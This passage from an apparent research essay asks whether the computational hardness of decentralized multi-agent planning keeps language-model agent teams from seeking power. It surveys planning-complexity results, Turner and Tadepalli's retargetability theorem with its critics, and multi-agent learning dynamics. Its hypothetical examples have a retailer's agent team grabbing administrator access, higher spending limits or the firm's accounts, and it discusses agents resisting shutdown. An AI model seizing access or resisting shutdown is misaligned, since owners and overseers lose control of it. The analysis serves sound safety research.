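Allen and Zilberstein prove that the problem in the fourth row is as hard as the general case, even though each agent is scored separately, because each agent's choices still change what the other sees and can do. Suppose the retailer scores its purchasing agent on costs and its pricing agent on revenue, and adds the two scores. If the purchasing agent chooses a cheap but slow supplier, the pricing agent is left with empty shelves. The planner must account for such effects to find the best joint policy.

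For the last row, Allen and Zilberstein give the example of two people who act independently except that they share one rowboat for crossing a stream. Once one has taken it across, the other can't. The retailer's agents are in the same position if they draw on a single budget, since the others can't spend money that one has already spent. Even this kind of link can make planning NEXP-complete, although Allen and Zilberstein stress that many such problems are easy.

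The difficulty of planning also depends on how many links there are between members' work. Allen and Zilberstein also consider teams in which certain events in one member's work change the effects of another's actions, as when one must finish a part before the other can install it. Planning for such a team is NEXP-complete if the number of these links can grow in proportion to the number of states. It drops to NP if the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, which for a million states means roughly 20 links. So a manager who divides work into nearly separate tickets also makes it easier to plan.

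### Planning from what everyone knows

Most teams share some information and keep some private. Control theorists have a method for this case that divides what members know into common information, which all of them have, and each member's private information. Garrido-Merchán credits the method to Ashutosh Nayyar and colleagues in 2013.

The next step is to imagine a coordinator who sees only the common information. The right order may depend on a warning that only the purchasing agent has received, so the coordinator gives that agent a rule, such as "if your supplier has warned of a delay, order elsewhere; otherwise wait". Such a rule, called a prescription, gives an action for each thing the member might privately know. The members apply their prescriptions, some of the results become common information, and the coordinator issues new prescriptions.

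The coordinator is a single agent with a partial view, so it faces a POMDP. Its actions are sets of prescriptions, one for each member, and the hidden state includes everything the members know privately. Any joint policy corresponds to a strategy for the coordinator with the same expected reward, and vice versa. Solving the coordinator's POMDP therefore gives the team an optimal joint policy. The members can carry it out without a real coordinator, because each can work out the prescriptions from the common information.

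The difficulty is now the number of prescriptions. In the rescue example, each rescuer has two possible signals and two doors, and therefore four prescriptions, which makes 16 pairs. With three agents, eight possible pieces of private information and four actions, Garrido-Merchán counts 65,536 prescriptions per agent and about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations for a single step. He concludes that such methods are practical only when private information is small, which usually means someone has designed the problem to keep most observations public.

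The same count applies when agents share observations after a delay. Suppose two agents each choose between two actions and receive one of two observations per step, and each learns of the other's observation d steps after it occurs. At any moment, an agent's private information is its last d observations, which have 2^d possible sequences.

| Delay in steps | Private histories per agent | Prescriptions per agent | Pairs of prescriptions |
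|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 × 10⁹ | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

The number of possible rules grows doubly exponentially with the length of the task when agents can't communicate, but if they share information after a delay, the number at each step depends on the delay, not on how long the task has been running. A team with a short delay therefore faces a planning problem much closer to a single agent's than a team with a long one does.

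The coordinator must still keep track of common information that grows at every step. In *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, Liu and Zhang (2023) keep only a limited memory of this information. They prove that planning then takes quasi-polynomial time for several standard ways of sharing information. A typical quasi-polynomial function, n raised to the power log₂ n, is about 2 × 10¹³ for n = 100, compared with a million for n³ and about 10³⁰ for 2ⁿ. Such methods avoid exponential growth but may still be too slow to use.

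Liu and Zhang's result relies on two main assumptions. The first is that the members share information in a regular way, so that common information only accumulates and private information changes by fixed rules. The second is that the observations are informative enough about the state that different beliefs about it lead to noticeably different observations. Liu and Zhang justify both assumptions by proving hardness results.

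Liu and Zhang's main planning result guarantees an approximate equilibrium, a joint policy that no member could improve much by changing only its own part. This may be far from the team's best joint policy. They call finding the best one "a more challenging goal" and obtain quasi-polynomial methods for it only under further assumptions about the structure of the problem. Their work is consistent with the hardness theorem, but it describes a class of partly decentralized teams for which planning is easier than the theorem suggests.

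### How far exact solvers get

*A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, March 2026) models a situation close to that of agents with a shared log they cannot always reach. The team has a common memory, called a blackboard. Connected members add their actions and observations to it and act on its contents, while the others rely on their own memories until they can reconnect. Whether a member is connected can depend on the state and on what the team does.

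Planning in this model is NEXP-complete, which is unsurprising because the model includes teams whose members never connect. Al-Husseini and colleagues also built an exact solver and tested it on small standard problems, using a 12-core desktop processor with limits of 20 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory. They compared teams that had intermittent contact with teams that had none and teams that had full sharing.

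In a version of the tiger game without communication, exact planning took one second for eight steps, six seconds for nine and 271 seconds for ten. With intermittent or full sharing, ten steps took less than a second. In a box-pushing problem, planning without communication ran out of memory at five steps, while planning with intermittent or full sharing took about a second.

Partial contact can make planning harder than no contact. In a simulated evacuation of patients by aircraft and boats, the solver took one second to plan eight steps with full sharing and 156 seconds with none, but it ran out of memory with intermittent contact. When contact is intermittent, the solver has to plan both for members that are connected and for members that are not.

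Intermittent contact can be almost as valuable as constant contact. Over seven steps of the evacuation, the best joint policy earned 6.62 with constant contact, 6.36 with intermittent contact and 3.27 with none. A team in intermittent contact may therefore behave much like a centralized one, even though its problem formally remains in the hardest class. In a firefighting problem, however, intermittent contact added nothing.

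Approximate methods can plan further ahead. In another experiment, Allen planned 40 steps for two agents pushing boxes, a problem with 100 states. The methods he used keep only a few candidate policies at each step. Planning for one version of the problem took about 100 seconds with one candidate per agent and more than 16,000 seconds with five. Three candidates achieved most of the value that five did, though Allen could not compare this with the optimum.

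Teams of language models work on tasks with far more than ten steps and 100 states, so exact planning is infeasible for them. This supports the claim that such teams will not compute an optimal joint policy in general. But instead of using exact solvers, their developers rely on training and instructions, which may produce good policies without any guarantee.

### Where teams of language models fall

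There is no standard way to measure where a language-model team falls between a single agent and a fully decentralized team, but the results above indicate which features matter.

A shared log turns private observations into common information, provided that agents write down what they see and the others read it. Even agents with access to the whole log may be unable to read it all, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. If ten agents each produce 100,000 tokens of notes and tool output (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one), the log contains a million tokens, and the agents may have to work from summaries. If they all use the same summary, it still counts as common information. Liu and Zhang's method likewise discards part of what the team has shared. But if each agent keeps different parts of the log, they no longer share the same information,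 and the assumption that common information only accumulates no longer holds.

A lead agent can move a team towards the centralized case in two ways. It can have the others report everything and wait for orders, which effectively makes the team one agent with a partial view, but this takes time and fills the lead's context. Or it can send conditional instructions, such as "buy from the second supplier if the first is late", which are the kind of prescriptions the coordinator issues. In Shen and colleagues' software team, the project manager also split the work into tickets, which can reduce the links between tasks. Allen's results suggest that concentrating influence in one member tends to make planning easier, although his agents were far simpler.

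Using copies of one model helps less than it might seem, because copies may reason in the same way but don't automatically see the same things. In the tiling game, the winning policy is identical for both agents, yet finding it is still as hard as any problem in NEXP. Copies may be better at guessing what a partner will do when nobody has planned for them in advance, but the theorem doesn't address that difficulty, since it assumes a planner who knows every member's policy.

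Other features keep teams decentralized. An agent may read a web page or run a program and pass on only one line about it, so the details stay private. The owner may restrict access to customer records or passwords. Agents that work in parallel act on outdated information, and the possibilities multiply quickly as the delay grows (see the table of delays). Messages also cost money, take time, and use up some of the recipient's context. Shen and colleagues' coding agents could communicate only through requests for approval, which made them more decentralized than a team with an open channel would be.

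For the retailer, the difficulty of planning depends on the team's design. If the three agents post every sale, order and server bill to a short common record before each decision, they face roughly a single agent's problem. If they work through the day with separate tools and one shared budget, their problem has features that can make planning NEXP-complete, though there is no evidence that this particular business is a hard case. Step 2 is therefore formally true of most teams, but each design needs its own evidence that the team faces anything like the difficulty in the proof.

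A team may also become more or less decentralized as it works. In Al-Husseini and colleagues' model, actions can affect later communication, so the best joint policy may include going somewhere with a better connection. Software agents with permission to create files could similarly start their own shared record. An owner who relied on poor coordination for protection would have to prevent this, which might make the team perform worse. In the rescue example, going without a single message lowers the team's average reward from 6 points to 0.

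## Power-seeking predictions that do not assume optimal policies

Step 3 of the argument assumes that predictions of power-seeking are about optimal policies. This is true of the theorem about keeping options open that Turner and colleagues presented in 2021. The theorem covers only policies that earn the highest possible reward, so it doesn't apply to a team that cannot find its optimal joint policy.

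A year later, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, dropped this assumption. Its main theorem covers any decision procedure that people can redirect in the right way by changing its goal, however poor its choices are. Step 3 is therefore false as a general claim. Intractability can still matter, because people cannot redirect a procedure towards outcomes it cannot find.

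### Rearranging a goal

Turner and Tadepalli start with the video game Pac-Man. If the character goes left in the maze, a nearby ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the game then ends, so death, the cherry and the apple are the only outcomes. Going right counts as seeking power because it leaves two outcomes within reach instead of one.

Suppose a goal assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. There are six ways to do this, and the six resulting goals form an orbit. They differ only in which outcome gets which value. Turner and Tadepalli count how many goals in each orbit lead to one choice rather than the other.

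The table gives the probability that Pac-Man survives under four procedures. The maximizer picks the outcome with the highest value, and the minimizer picks the one with the lowest. The satisficer picks at random among the outcomes with a value of at least 3. The last procedure draws two of the three outcomes at random, with replacement, and keeps the better one.

| Value of death, cherry, apple | Maximizer | Minimizer | Satisficer | Better of two random draws |
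|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 4/9 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 4/9 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 6/9 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 6/9 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8/9 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8/9 |
| Average | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The maximizer survives under four of the six goals. The minimizer, which does as badly as possible by its own goal, survives under a different set of four. The satisficer is more likely to survive than to die under two goals and equally likely to do either under the other four. Drawing two outcomes at random, a very weak form of search, makes survival more likely than death under four goals. Turner and Tadepalli prove that similar tendencies hold for every procedure that depends only on the expected values of its options.

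The averages are all the same because each procedure selects an outcome based only on its value, not on which outcome it is. Over the whole orbit, each procedure therefore selects each of the three outcomes a third of the time. Poor optimization makes Pac-Man more likely to die only if the procedure's mistakes are biased towards death.

The same reasoning applies to step 4, the claim that a team that fails to find the optimal policy also avoids the power-seeking that goes with it. Bad planning supports this claim only if the team's mistakes lean towards outcomes that leave it with little power.

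### The counting theorem

In the general theorem, let A and B be two sets of outcomes, such as death for A and the two fruits for B. Let θ be the goal parameter, and let p(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure brings about an outcome in A when its goal is θ. A goal favours B if p(B | θ) is greater than p(A | θ), and favours A if the reverse is true.

A procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if a single rearrangement turns every goal that favours A into one that favours B. For the maximizer, swapping the values of death and the cherry does this. If a procedure is simply retargetable from A to B, at least as many goals in every orbit favour B as favour A.

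A procedure is n-fold retargetable if, for each orbit, there are n rearrangements that meet three conditions:

1. Each of them turns every goal that favours A into one that favours B.
2. The new goals all belong to Θ, the set of goals under consideration.
3. Two different rearrangements never produce the same new goal, even if they start from different goals.

Theorem 3.6 states that, for such a procedure, at least n times as many goals in each orbit favour B as favour A.

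The proof is a counting argument. Suppose N goals in an orbit favour A. Each of the n rearrangements turns these into N different goals, because a rearrangement never turns two goals into the same one. By the third condition, no two rearrangements produce the same goal, so together they produce nN different goals, all in the orbit and all favouring B.

In Pac-Man, the maximizer has two goals that favour death: (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5). Swapping the values of death and the cherry turns them into (5, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 5). Swapping death and the apple gives (0, 5, 10) and (5, 0, 10). So two goals favour death and four favour survival.

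The tendency grows with the number of options. Turner and colleagues had conjectured that if going right leads to 500 times as many options as going left, then going right is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions. The 2022 paper proves this when the options on the right contain 500 relabelled copies of the options on the left.

The goal parameter can be something other than a reward. In another of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, it is a number from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man dies only if the number is 1. This procedure is five-fold retargetable because 1 can be swapped with any of the five other numbers. A procedure that always walks into the ghost is not retargetable, since changing the parameter makes no difference. For a team of language models, the parameter could be a choice among written assignments.

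### From a count to a prediction

Thorstad argues that we can infer little about how an agent will behave from counts of this kind. He is criticizing the earlier theorem about optimal policies, but he expects many of his points to apply to its successors.

In one of his examples, he can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. He would rob her if the two values were swapped, but that doesn't mean he could easily have had the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of ways of assigning the values that favour a crime, but it doesn't make him much more likely to commit one.

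This is a sound objection to treating the count as a probability. The average of 2/3 in the Pac-Man table is a share of goals, and it can be read as a probability only if every goal in the orbit is equally likely. Designers use training to make some goals more likely than others.

The objection is weaker against a training procedure that people deliberately use for many purposes. The retailer's owner might reward the team for profit this year and for market share next year, and a firm that sells agent teams might serve thousands of owners. But real objectives aren't spread evenly over an orbit, because no owner would reward a team for emptying the shelves and sending customers away.

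In Thorstad's second example, designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Inside, it can move freely between harmless activities such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most arrangements of the rewards favour going there. If agents would go there, designers have an easy way to make them safe. But agents might instead treat all the states in Dreamland as much the same, in which case counting each state as a separate option is a poor guide to their behaviour, including whether they avoid shutdown.

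The 2022 theorem allows a partial answer, because its second condition counts only the goals in Θ. If nobody would reward one way of counting sheep more than another, goals that distinguish between them don't belong in Θ, and Dreamland no longer offers a large set of options. But anyone who gives this answer must also say which goals are realistic and show that most of them still favour power. For the retailer, the argument would depend on how useful money and computing capacity are for very different goals, and counting states does not establish that.

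Thorstad's distinction between seeking power and disempowering humanity also applies to the theorem. He cites Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, for example by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. The distinction matters for how dangerous power-seeking would be, but step 3 concerns only whether the theorem's prediction depends on optimal policies.

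### Options that power cannot rank

Even if the goals in an orbit are equally likely, there may be no clear sense in which one option gives more power than another. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines this problem with decision trees. Each branch offers the agent a set of lotteries it could bring about from there, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes.

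Tarsney assumes we know only that the agent has a goal and that no outcome is favoured in advance. He proves that if one branch offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first branch extends the choice of lotteries in every direction, the agent will almost surely choose it and would accept at least a small risk to reach it. Tarsney suggests that survival, free information and all-purpose resources such as money roughly fit this pattern.

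But most real choices involve trade-offs. Suppose the retailer's year can end in one of three ways and the team must choose between two deals. The first deal lets the team rule out one ending of its choice, leaving the other two equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one ending of its choice to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others.

If the team's goal assigns 1 to two of the endings and 0 to the third, the first deal is worth 1 and the second 0.8. If the goal assigns 1 to only one ending and 0 to the other two, the first deal is worth 0.5 and the second 0.6. An agent satisfied by either of two endings therefore prefers the first deal, because it rules out the worst ending, while an agent satisfied by only one prefers the second, because it gives a better chance of the best. Without knowing more about the agent's goals, nobody can say which deal gives it more power.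 Tarsney uses examples of this form to prove that no complete ranking of situations, by power or by anything else, can predict which one an agent with an unknown goal is more likely to choose.

He concludes that convergence on power is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may be relatively uninformative in a world with many powerful parties, where seeking power is risky and demands resources. A team of business agents with limited permissions is much closer to the second situation.

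Tarsney's results assume optimal choices, because his agents maximize expected utility. The intractability of planning doesn't by itself justify setting these results aside, because a team can sometimes tell that one option is at least as good as another without solving either planning problem. For example, suppose someone offers a free radio to the two rescuers who cannot communicate. They can still carry out every plan they had before by leaving it switched off, so they can know that the radio won't lower the best score they could achieve, even if they couldn't compute that score with or without it. The same reasoning applies to a higher spending limit that the retailer's agents are free not to use.

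### A team as one procedure

Theorem 3.6 does not depend on the number of agents. It concerns any procedure that turns a goal parameter into probabilities of outcomes. We can treat training a team as one such procedure, in which the goal parameter is a shared reward and the resulting joint policy determines the probabilities of outcomes. If this procedure is retargetable, the theorem applies to a team of three agents just as it does to one, and neither the developer nor the team needs to find the optimal joint policy.

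Applying the theorem to teams is an inference. Turner and Tadepalli analyse single decision-makers, and they write that they do not yet see how to apply the theorem to partially observable problems with infinitely many states. A team task with finitely many steps, states, actions and observations avoids that difficulty, because it has only finitely many deterministic joint policies, and each gives every outcome a definite probability.

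But the procedure must be retargetable over outcomes that the team can bring about, and private observations can shrink that set. Without communication, the two rescuers can ensure that they both enter the left door or that they both enter the right one. They can't ensure that they both enter the victim's door, though a planner who knew where the victim was could do so. Counting "both rescuers reach the victim" as an outcome the team can guarantee would therefore overstate its options.

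The training must also be able to reach those outcomes when they are rewarded. If rewarding the retailer's team for something that requires administrator access never leads to a joint policy that obtains the access, the training isn't retargetable in that direction. Intractability can still matter here, because it could prevent training from finding such a policy.

The theory of power is also less developed for teams than for single agents. In *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, Turner (2019) left a formal treatment of several agents to later work. Stavrianos, in a research project that Turner mentored, proposed a definition of power for games in which each player has its own goal. Under this definition, a player's power is the best expected reward it could obtain given how the others play, averaged over the goals it might have.

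Stavrianos's main result is about games in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so one player's gain is another's loss. In these games, the sum of the players' powers is at least that total, and equals it exactly when every player is responding as well as possible to the others. For example, two beginners at chess can both have the power to win, because perfect play would beat either of them. As they improve, each loses the chance to exploit the other's mistakes.

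A team with one shared reward is at the opposite extreme. For such a team, Stavrianos conjectures but does not prove that each player's power adds up to what it would be if all the others did exactly what that player wanted.

Measured power depends on whether the definition holds the teammates' behaviour fixed. Suppose two agents each press a left or a right button, and the possible outcomes are both left, both right and a mismatch. If each outcome's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a pair that can choose freely among the three has an expected best reward of 3/4. If one agent always presses left, the other can choose between only two outcomes, and the expected best reward falls to 2/3. A team that can't coordinate therefore has less power than its members' permissions suggest, and it would gain power just by learning to act together.

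Delay can reduce power too. Turner's 2019 paper compares two states. From the first, an agent can go directly to either of two final states. From the second, it can reach any of three, but only after waiting a step. With rewards drawn as in the button example, the second state gives more power only if the discount factor is above 2/3. A team that must exchange messages before it can use new resources therefore gains less from them if its goal weights early rewards heavily.

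One team member can gain power without another losing any. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they will accept whatever toppings any one of them suggests. Each friend then has complete power over the order. Agents that share a reward are more like these friends than like opponents in chess. They have little reason to compete with one another for resources, but their shared goal may still give them reason to take resources from people outside the team.

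### When training cannot reach the options

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the role of competence with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game is notoriously hard for learning algorithms because it rarely gives a reward.

At the start, the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. A procedure that picks whichever first action has the highest reward is four-fold retargetable from "down" to the other four actions, so for most goals it doesn't go down. Suppose every action except "down" leads to death. Most goals that depend on where the player ends up would then favour going down, which keeps the rest of the temple within reach. For most goals, the procedure would still choose one of the other actions, and the player would die. Whether a procedure tends to seek power therefore depends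 on whether changing its goal redirects the final outcome, not just its immediate actions.

Turner and Tadepalli also point out that turning a steering wheel at random usually lands the car in a ditch, whereas driving to a randomly chosen destination requires staying on the road. Severe miscoordination resembles random steering. If a team's members keep undoing one another's work, the team may never reach the outcomes that require power, even though its members' separate actions vary a great deal.

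For most goals, a planner that could choose any screen reachable within 1,000 steps would leave the first room, since far more of those screens lie outside the room than inside it. But people normally train players for such games with learning algorithms, which may not find the way out.

Players trained with DQN, a learning algorithm published in 2015, don't leave the game's first room. This holds whatever values the designers assign to the keys, swords, torches and amulets, because a reward the player never encounters can't influence what it learns. Turner and Tadepalli conclude that DQN is not retargetable out of the first room.

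Turner and Tadepalli contrast it with a hypothetical algorithm that can explore three more rooms, where the player can also find a sword. If the trained player stays in the first room for the key, the goal must assign more value to a key than to a sword. Swapping these two values sends the player out to get the sword, so the algorithm is retargetable. They expect Go-Explore, published by Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues in 2021, to be even more retargetable. It can find many parts of the level and record how to return to them. Their argument about Go-Explore is informal, and they describe the broader claim that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable as speculation.

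DQN is the best case for the intractability argument. A method that cannot find the joint policies that lead to power will not produce them, however much reward they would earn. But DQN failed because it did not explore one fixed, single-player game well enough, and a better algorithm overcame this within six years. The failure did not follow from the hardness theorem for teams. Turner and Tadepalli gave a similar explanation for why trained agents were not resisting shutdown in 2022. In their view, the agents still had an incentive to resist but could not yet learn such complex sequences of actions.

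They also conjecture that, under mild conditions, a procedure that approaches a retargetable one the longer it runs will show the same tendency after some finite time. This would cover many methods that would find the optimum if they ran forever. However, the conjecture gives little guidance about teams because it does not bound that time, which for a hard team problem could be far longer than anyone could run the procedure.

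In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner responds to the claim that an AI cannot take over the world because complexity theory limits how intelligently anything can behave. He compares this to claiming that Hitler could not have conquered the world because planning supply lines to North America would have required him to solve NP-hard problems efficiently. An army needs workable supply lines, not optimal ones. This is a good reply to anyone who treats worst-case hardness as a general barrier. But it doesn't show that a particular training method will find a workable route to power, and some methods, such as DQN, don't.

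### Rewards and what agents learn from them

Turner has since warned against reading reward functions as specifications of an agent's goals. In a note now above Stavrianos's article on Turner's website, he calls this a misconception that can seriously damage a person's understanding of how AI works. He writes that a reward signal mostly determines how strongly each piece of experience changes the network. The trained agent need not be trying to obtain reward.

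Turner and Tadepalli had already made this point in a footnote. They add that rewarding an agent during training doesn't ensure that it will pursue reward in situations unlike those it trained on.

This is a serious problem for using the theorem about optimal policies to predict what trained agents will do. Such a prediction assumes that training produces a policy close to optimal for the given reward, in new situations as well as familiar ones. The theorem about retargetable procedures requires only that changing the reward changes the resulting behaviour in the right way, whether or not the agent wants the reward.

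A real training process may not meet this condition. Swapping two rewards may not swap the behaviour, because the network may learn some habits more easily than others or may have acquired some before the team's training began. Testing this would require training teams with different rewards and comparing what they do.

Language models are a good example, because they already have many habits before they are given a goal. Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. If a model behaves this way whatever goal it receives, its conduct isn't retargetable towards that outcome, just as Pac-Man's isn't if he always walks into the ghost.

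An answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what a model would do with tools during a long task. Even if the habit is reliable, the protection comes from the model's training, not from the difficulty of planning. It would work equally well for a single agent, and it might fail in a team that planned perfectly.

### A trainer that sometimes finds more options

Most training methods probably fall between always finding the larger set of options and never finding it. As a simple model of such a method, suppose the retailer's team can reach one of three outcomes. In the default outcome, it works within its existing permissions. It can reach the other two only by first obtaining administrator access.

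Training has probability r of finding a way to obtain the access. If it does, the team brings about whichever of the three outcomes ranks highest under its goal. If it doesn't, the team stays with the default. The goal can assign three different values to the outcomes in any of the six possible orders, as in Pac-Man.

Under two of the six goals, the default is the best outcome, so the team always stays there. Under the other four, the team reaches the larger set with probability r and otherwise stays with the default, so it is more likely to reach the larger set than to stay only if r is above 1/2.

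| r | Goals that favour the larger set | Goals that favour the default | Cases in which the team reaches the larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 6 | 7% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 6 | 27% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 2 | 40% |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 67% |

The last column gives the average over all goals and training runs, 2r/3. At r = 0.4, all six goals favour the default, so the training is not retargetable and the theorem predicts no tendency towards power. A defender of the intractability argument can fairly say that this is due to the difficulty of the search. But the team still reaches the larger set, and so obtains administrator access, in about 27% of cases.

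As r passes 1/2, the share of teams that obtain administrator access rises steadily, but the theorem's prediction changes abruptly because it depends only on which set is more likely under each goal. At r = 0.6 the theorem predicts a tendency towards power, even though 60% of cases still end in the default. An owner who wants to know how often a team will obtain access therefore needs the share rather than the theorem's prediction.

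The share also depends on how many outcomes the access makes possible. If it makes nine possible instead of two, the default is best for only one goal in ten, and the share is 0.9r, or 36% at r = 0.4. In this model the share can never exceed r, however many outcomes the access adds. A difficult search can therefore protect people from power-seeking, but the protection is strong only if r is small.

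In a real team, the value of r would differ between routes to power. Getting a higher spending limit might take a single request by one agent, so the team could easily learn to do it in training. Taking over the firm's accounts might require all three agents to act in a precise sequence on information they don't share, and the team might almost never learn to do that. The theorem can apply to the outcomes that training readily produces even if it can't produce others. If most of those outcomes involve a higher spending limit, and a change of goal can steer the team towards any of them, then for most goals the team will tend to seek the higher limit.

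r can also depend on the goal. If a developer gives small rewards for progress, training may find outcomes that it would have missed with a single reward at the end. r can also rise when the developer switches to a better algorithm, as the difference between DQN and Go-Explore suggests. Neither the hardness theorem nor the counting theorem gives the value of r for any real team. That value depends on what learning methods find in practice and on how much searching each route to power takes.

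## What learning methods settle on in team problems

Step 4 of the argument is that a team that doesn't find the optimal joint policy also avoids the power-seeking that goes with it. Developers usually train agents by reinforcement learning instead of computing a joint policy. The agents try actions and become more likely to repeat those that earned more reward. Training usually ends short of the optimum, so step 4 holds only if the policies that training produces leave the team with little power.

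### The climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) uses a small game to show how training can go wrong. Two agents each choose A, B or C at the same time, without communicating, and both receive the reward in the table.

| | Column agent chooses A | Column agent chooses B | Column agent chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row agent chooses A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
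| Row agent chooses B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row agent chooses C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A planner with this table would immediately choose A for both agents. Agents that must discover the rewards by playing have a harder task, because what each learns about its own actions depends on what the other is doing.

### Improving one agent at a time

One method starts from any joint policy, holds every agent's policy fixed except one, and gives that agent its best reply to the others. It repeats this for each agent in turn until no agent can improve. Garrido-Merchán points out that an agent can correctly treat its partners as part of the environment only while their policies are frozen, as they are during each of these updates.

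Every change raises the team's expected reward, so the method never returns to an earlier joint policy. It stops at a local optimum, a joint policy that no member can improve by changing only its own part.

If both agents in the climbing game start with C, the team earns 5. The row agent can raise the reward to 6 by switching to B, and the column agent can then raise it to 7 by also switching to B. After that, neither agent can gain by switching alone, since switching to A would lower the reward to −30 and switching to C would lower it to 0 or 6, depending on which agent switched. The method therefore stops at 7, although the team could earn 11.

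The result depends on the starting point. If the row agent moves first, the method reaches 11 only when the column agent starts with A, so a random start succeeds a third of the time. A developer who tries ten random starts and keeps the best result will find 11 about 98% of the time. But in a long task, a random start is much less likely to contain the partner's half of a good joint plan, so restarting helps less.

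### Agents that learn separately

The independent learners that Claus and Boutilier studied don't take turns to improve. Each keeps an estimate Q(a) of the reward from each of its own actions and ignores the other agent. After trying action a and receiving reward r, it updates the estimate:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + λ(r − Q(a))

The learning rate λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far one reward moves the estimate. The agents choose almost at random at first, then increasingly favour the action with the highest estimate. While the partner is still choosing at random, each estimate approaches the average reward for its action.

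| Action | Row agent's average | Column agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| A | −6.3 | −6.3 |
| B | −5.7 | −7.7 |
| C | 1.7 | 3.7 |

C looks best to both agents, so both drift towards it. Once the column agent is mostly choosing C, the row agent discovers that B earns 6 and switches to it, and then the column agent switches to B too. In Claus and Boutilier's experiment, the learners' payoff rose this way from 5 to 7 and stayed there.

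Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that observe each other's actions and estimate a value for each pair of actions. Such an agent can learn that both choosing A is worth 11. But it still weighs its options by how often its partner has chosen each action, so A has a low expected value if the partner rarely chooses it. These better-informed agents did not perform much differently.

Claus and Boutilier show that both kinds of learner almost surely converge to a local optimum if they keep trying every action but explore less and less over time. The guarantee doesn't cover which local optimum they reach. Claus and Boutilier also warn that it may have little practical value in complicated games, because the less the agents explore, the longer they take to leave a poor joint policy.

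### Relative overgeneralization

Researchers call the bias towards C relative overgeneralization. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that it arises when the actions in a poorer local optimum earn more on average against an arbitrary partner than the actions in a better one. The agents judge an action by how it does with all sorts of partners, when they should judge it by how it does with the right one.

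Shi and Liu (2022), in *CURO*, found the bias both in methods that estimate the value of actions and in methods that adjust the policy directly. Policy methods are vulnerable because they search locally, as *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) shows for games with continuous actions. In game-theoretic terms, Garrido-Merchán similarly describes noisy independent learners as selecting the "risk-dominant" outcome, which is safer when the partner is unpredictable, over the one that gives everyone the highest reward.

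This result supports step 4 best because the team's mistakes are biased in a consistent direction. Learners avoid gains that require exact joint action, which could include some routes to power.

Suppose two of the retailer's agents can get administrator access only if one requests it and the other approves it at the same moment. Success earns the team 3, an attempt by one agent alone sets off an alarm that loses it 6, and anything else earns 0. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses these rewards in an example. An attempt is worthwhile for an agent only if its partner makes the matching attempt more than two-thirds of the time. A partner choosing at random among three actions does so only a third of the time. Both agents therefore learn to avoid the attempt, and as each avoids it more, it becomes an even worse choice for the other.

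The bias gets much stronger when the plan needs more members or each member has more actions. Let g be the gain if every required member acts, and c the loss if only some do. For n members with k equally likely actions each, attempting beats not attempting only if g/c is greater than kⁿ⁻¹ − 1. The table shows this threshold for g/c.

| Members who must act together | 3 actions each | 10 actions each |
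|---|---|---|
| 1 | any gain is enough | any gain is enough |
| 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 80 |
| 4 | 7 | 728 |

Learners that start at random will learn to avoid a four-member plan with ten actions each unless the reward for success is more than 728 times the loss from a failed attempt. This threshold doesn't protect against a plan that one member can carry out alone.

This gives the intractability argument limited support. The climbing game has only nine outcomes, so the agents fail there because of how they learn, not because of the hardness the theorem describes. A better learning method could remove the protection, as with DQN in Montezuma's Revenge.

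The calculation also assumes that agents start by acting at random, which language models don't do. They have learned from human text, in which people routinely approve requests. If that makes the partner cooperate 60% of the time from the start, cooperation already exceeds the two-fifths threshold, and further training will strengthen the joint attempt.

### Training together, acting apart

A common way to train a team is to use all available information during training but let each agent act alone afterwards. In the actor-critic version of this method, each agent has a policy, called the actor, which can use only what that agent has observed. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from the agents' actions. The critic may see every agent's observations and actions because the developer discards it after training.

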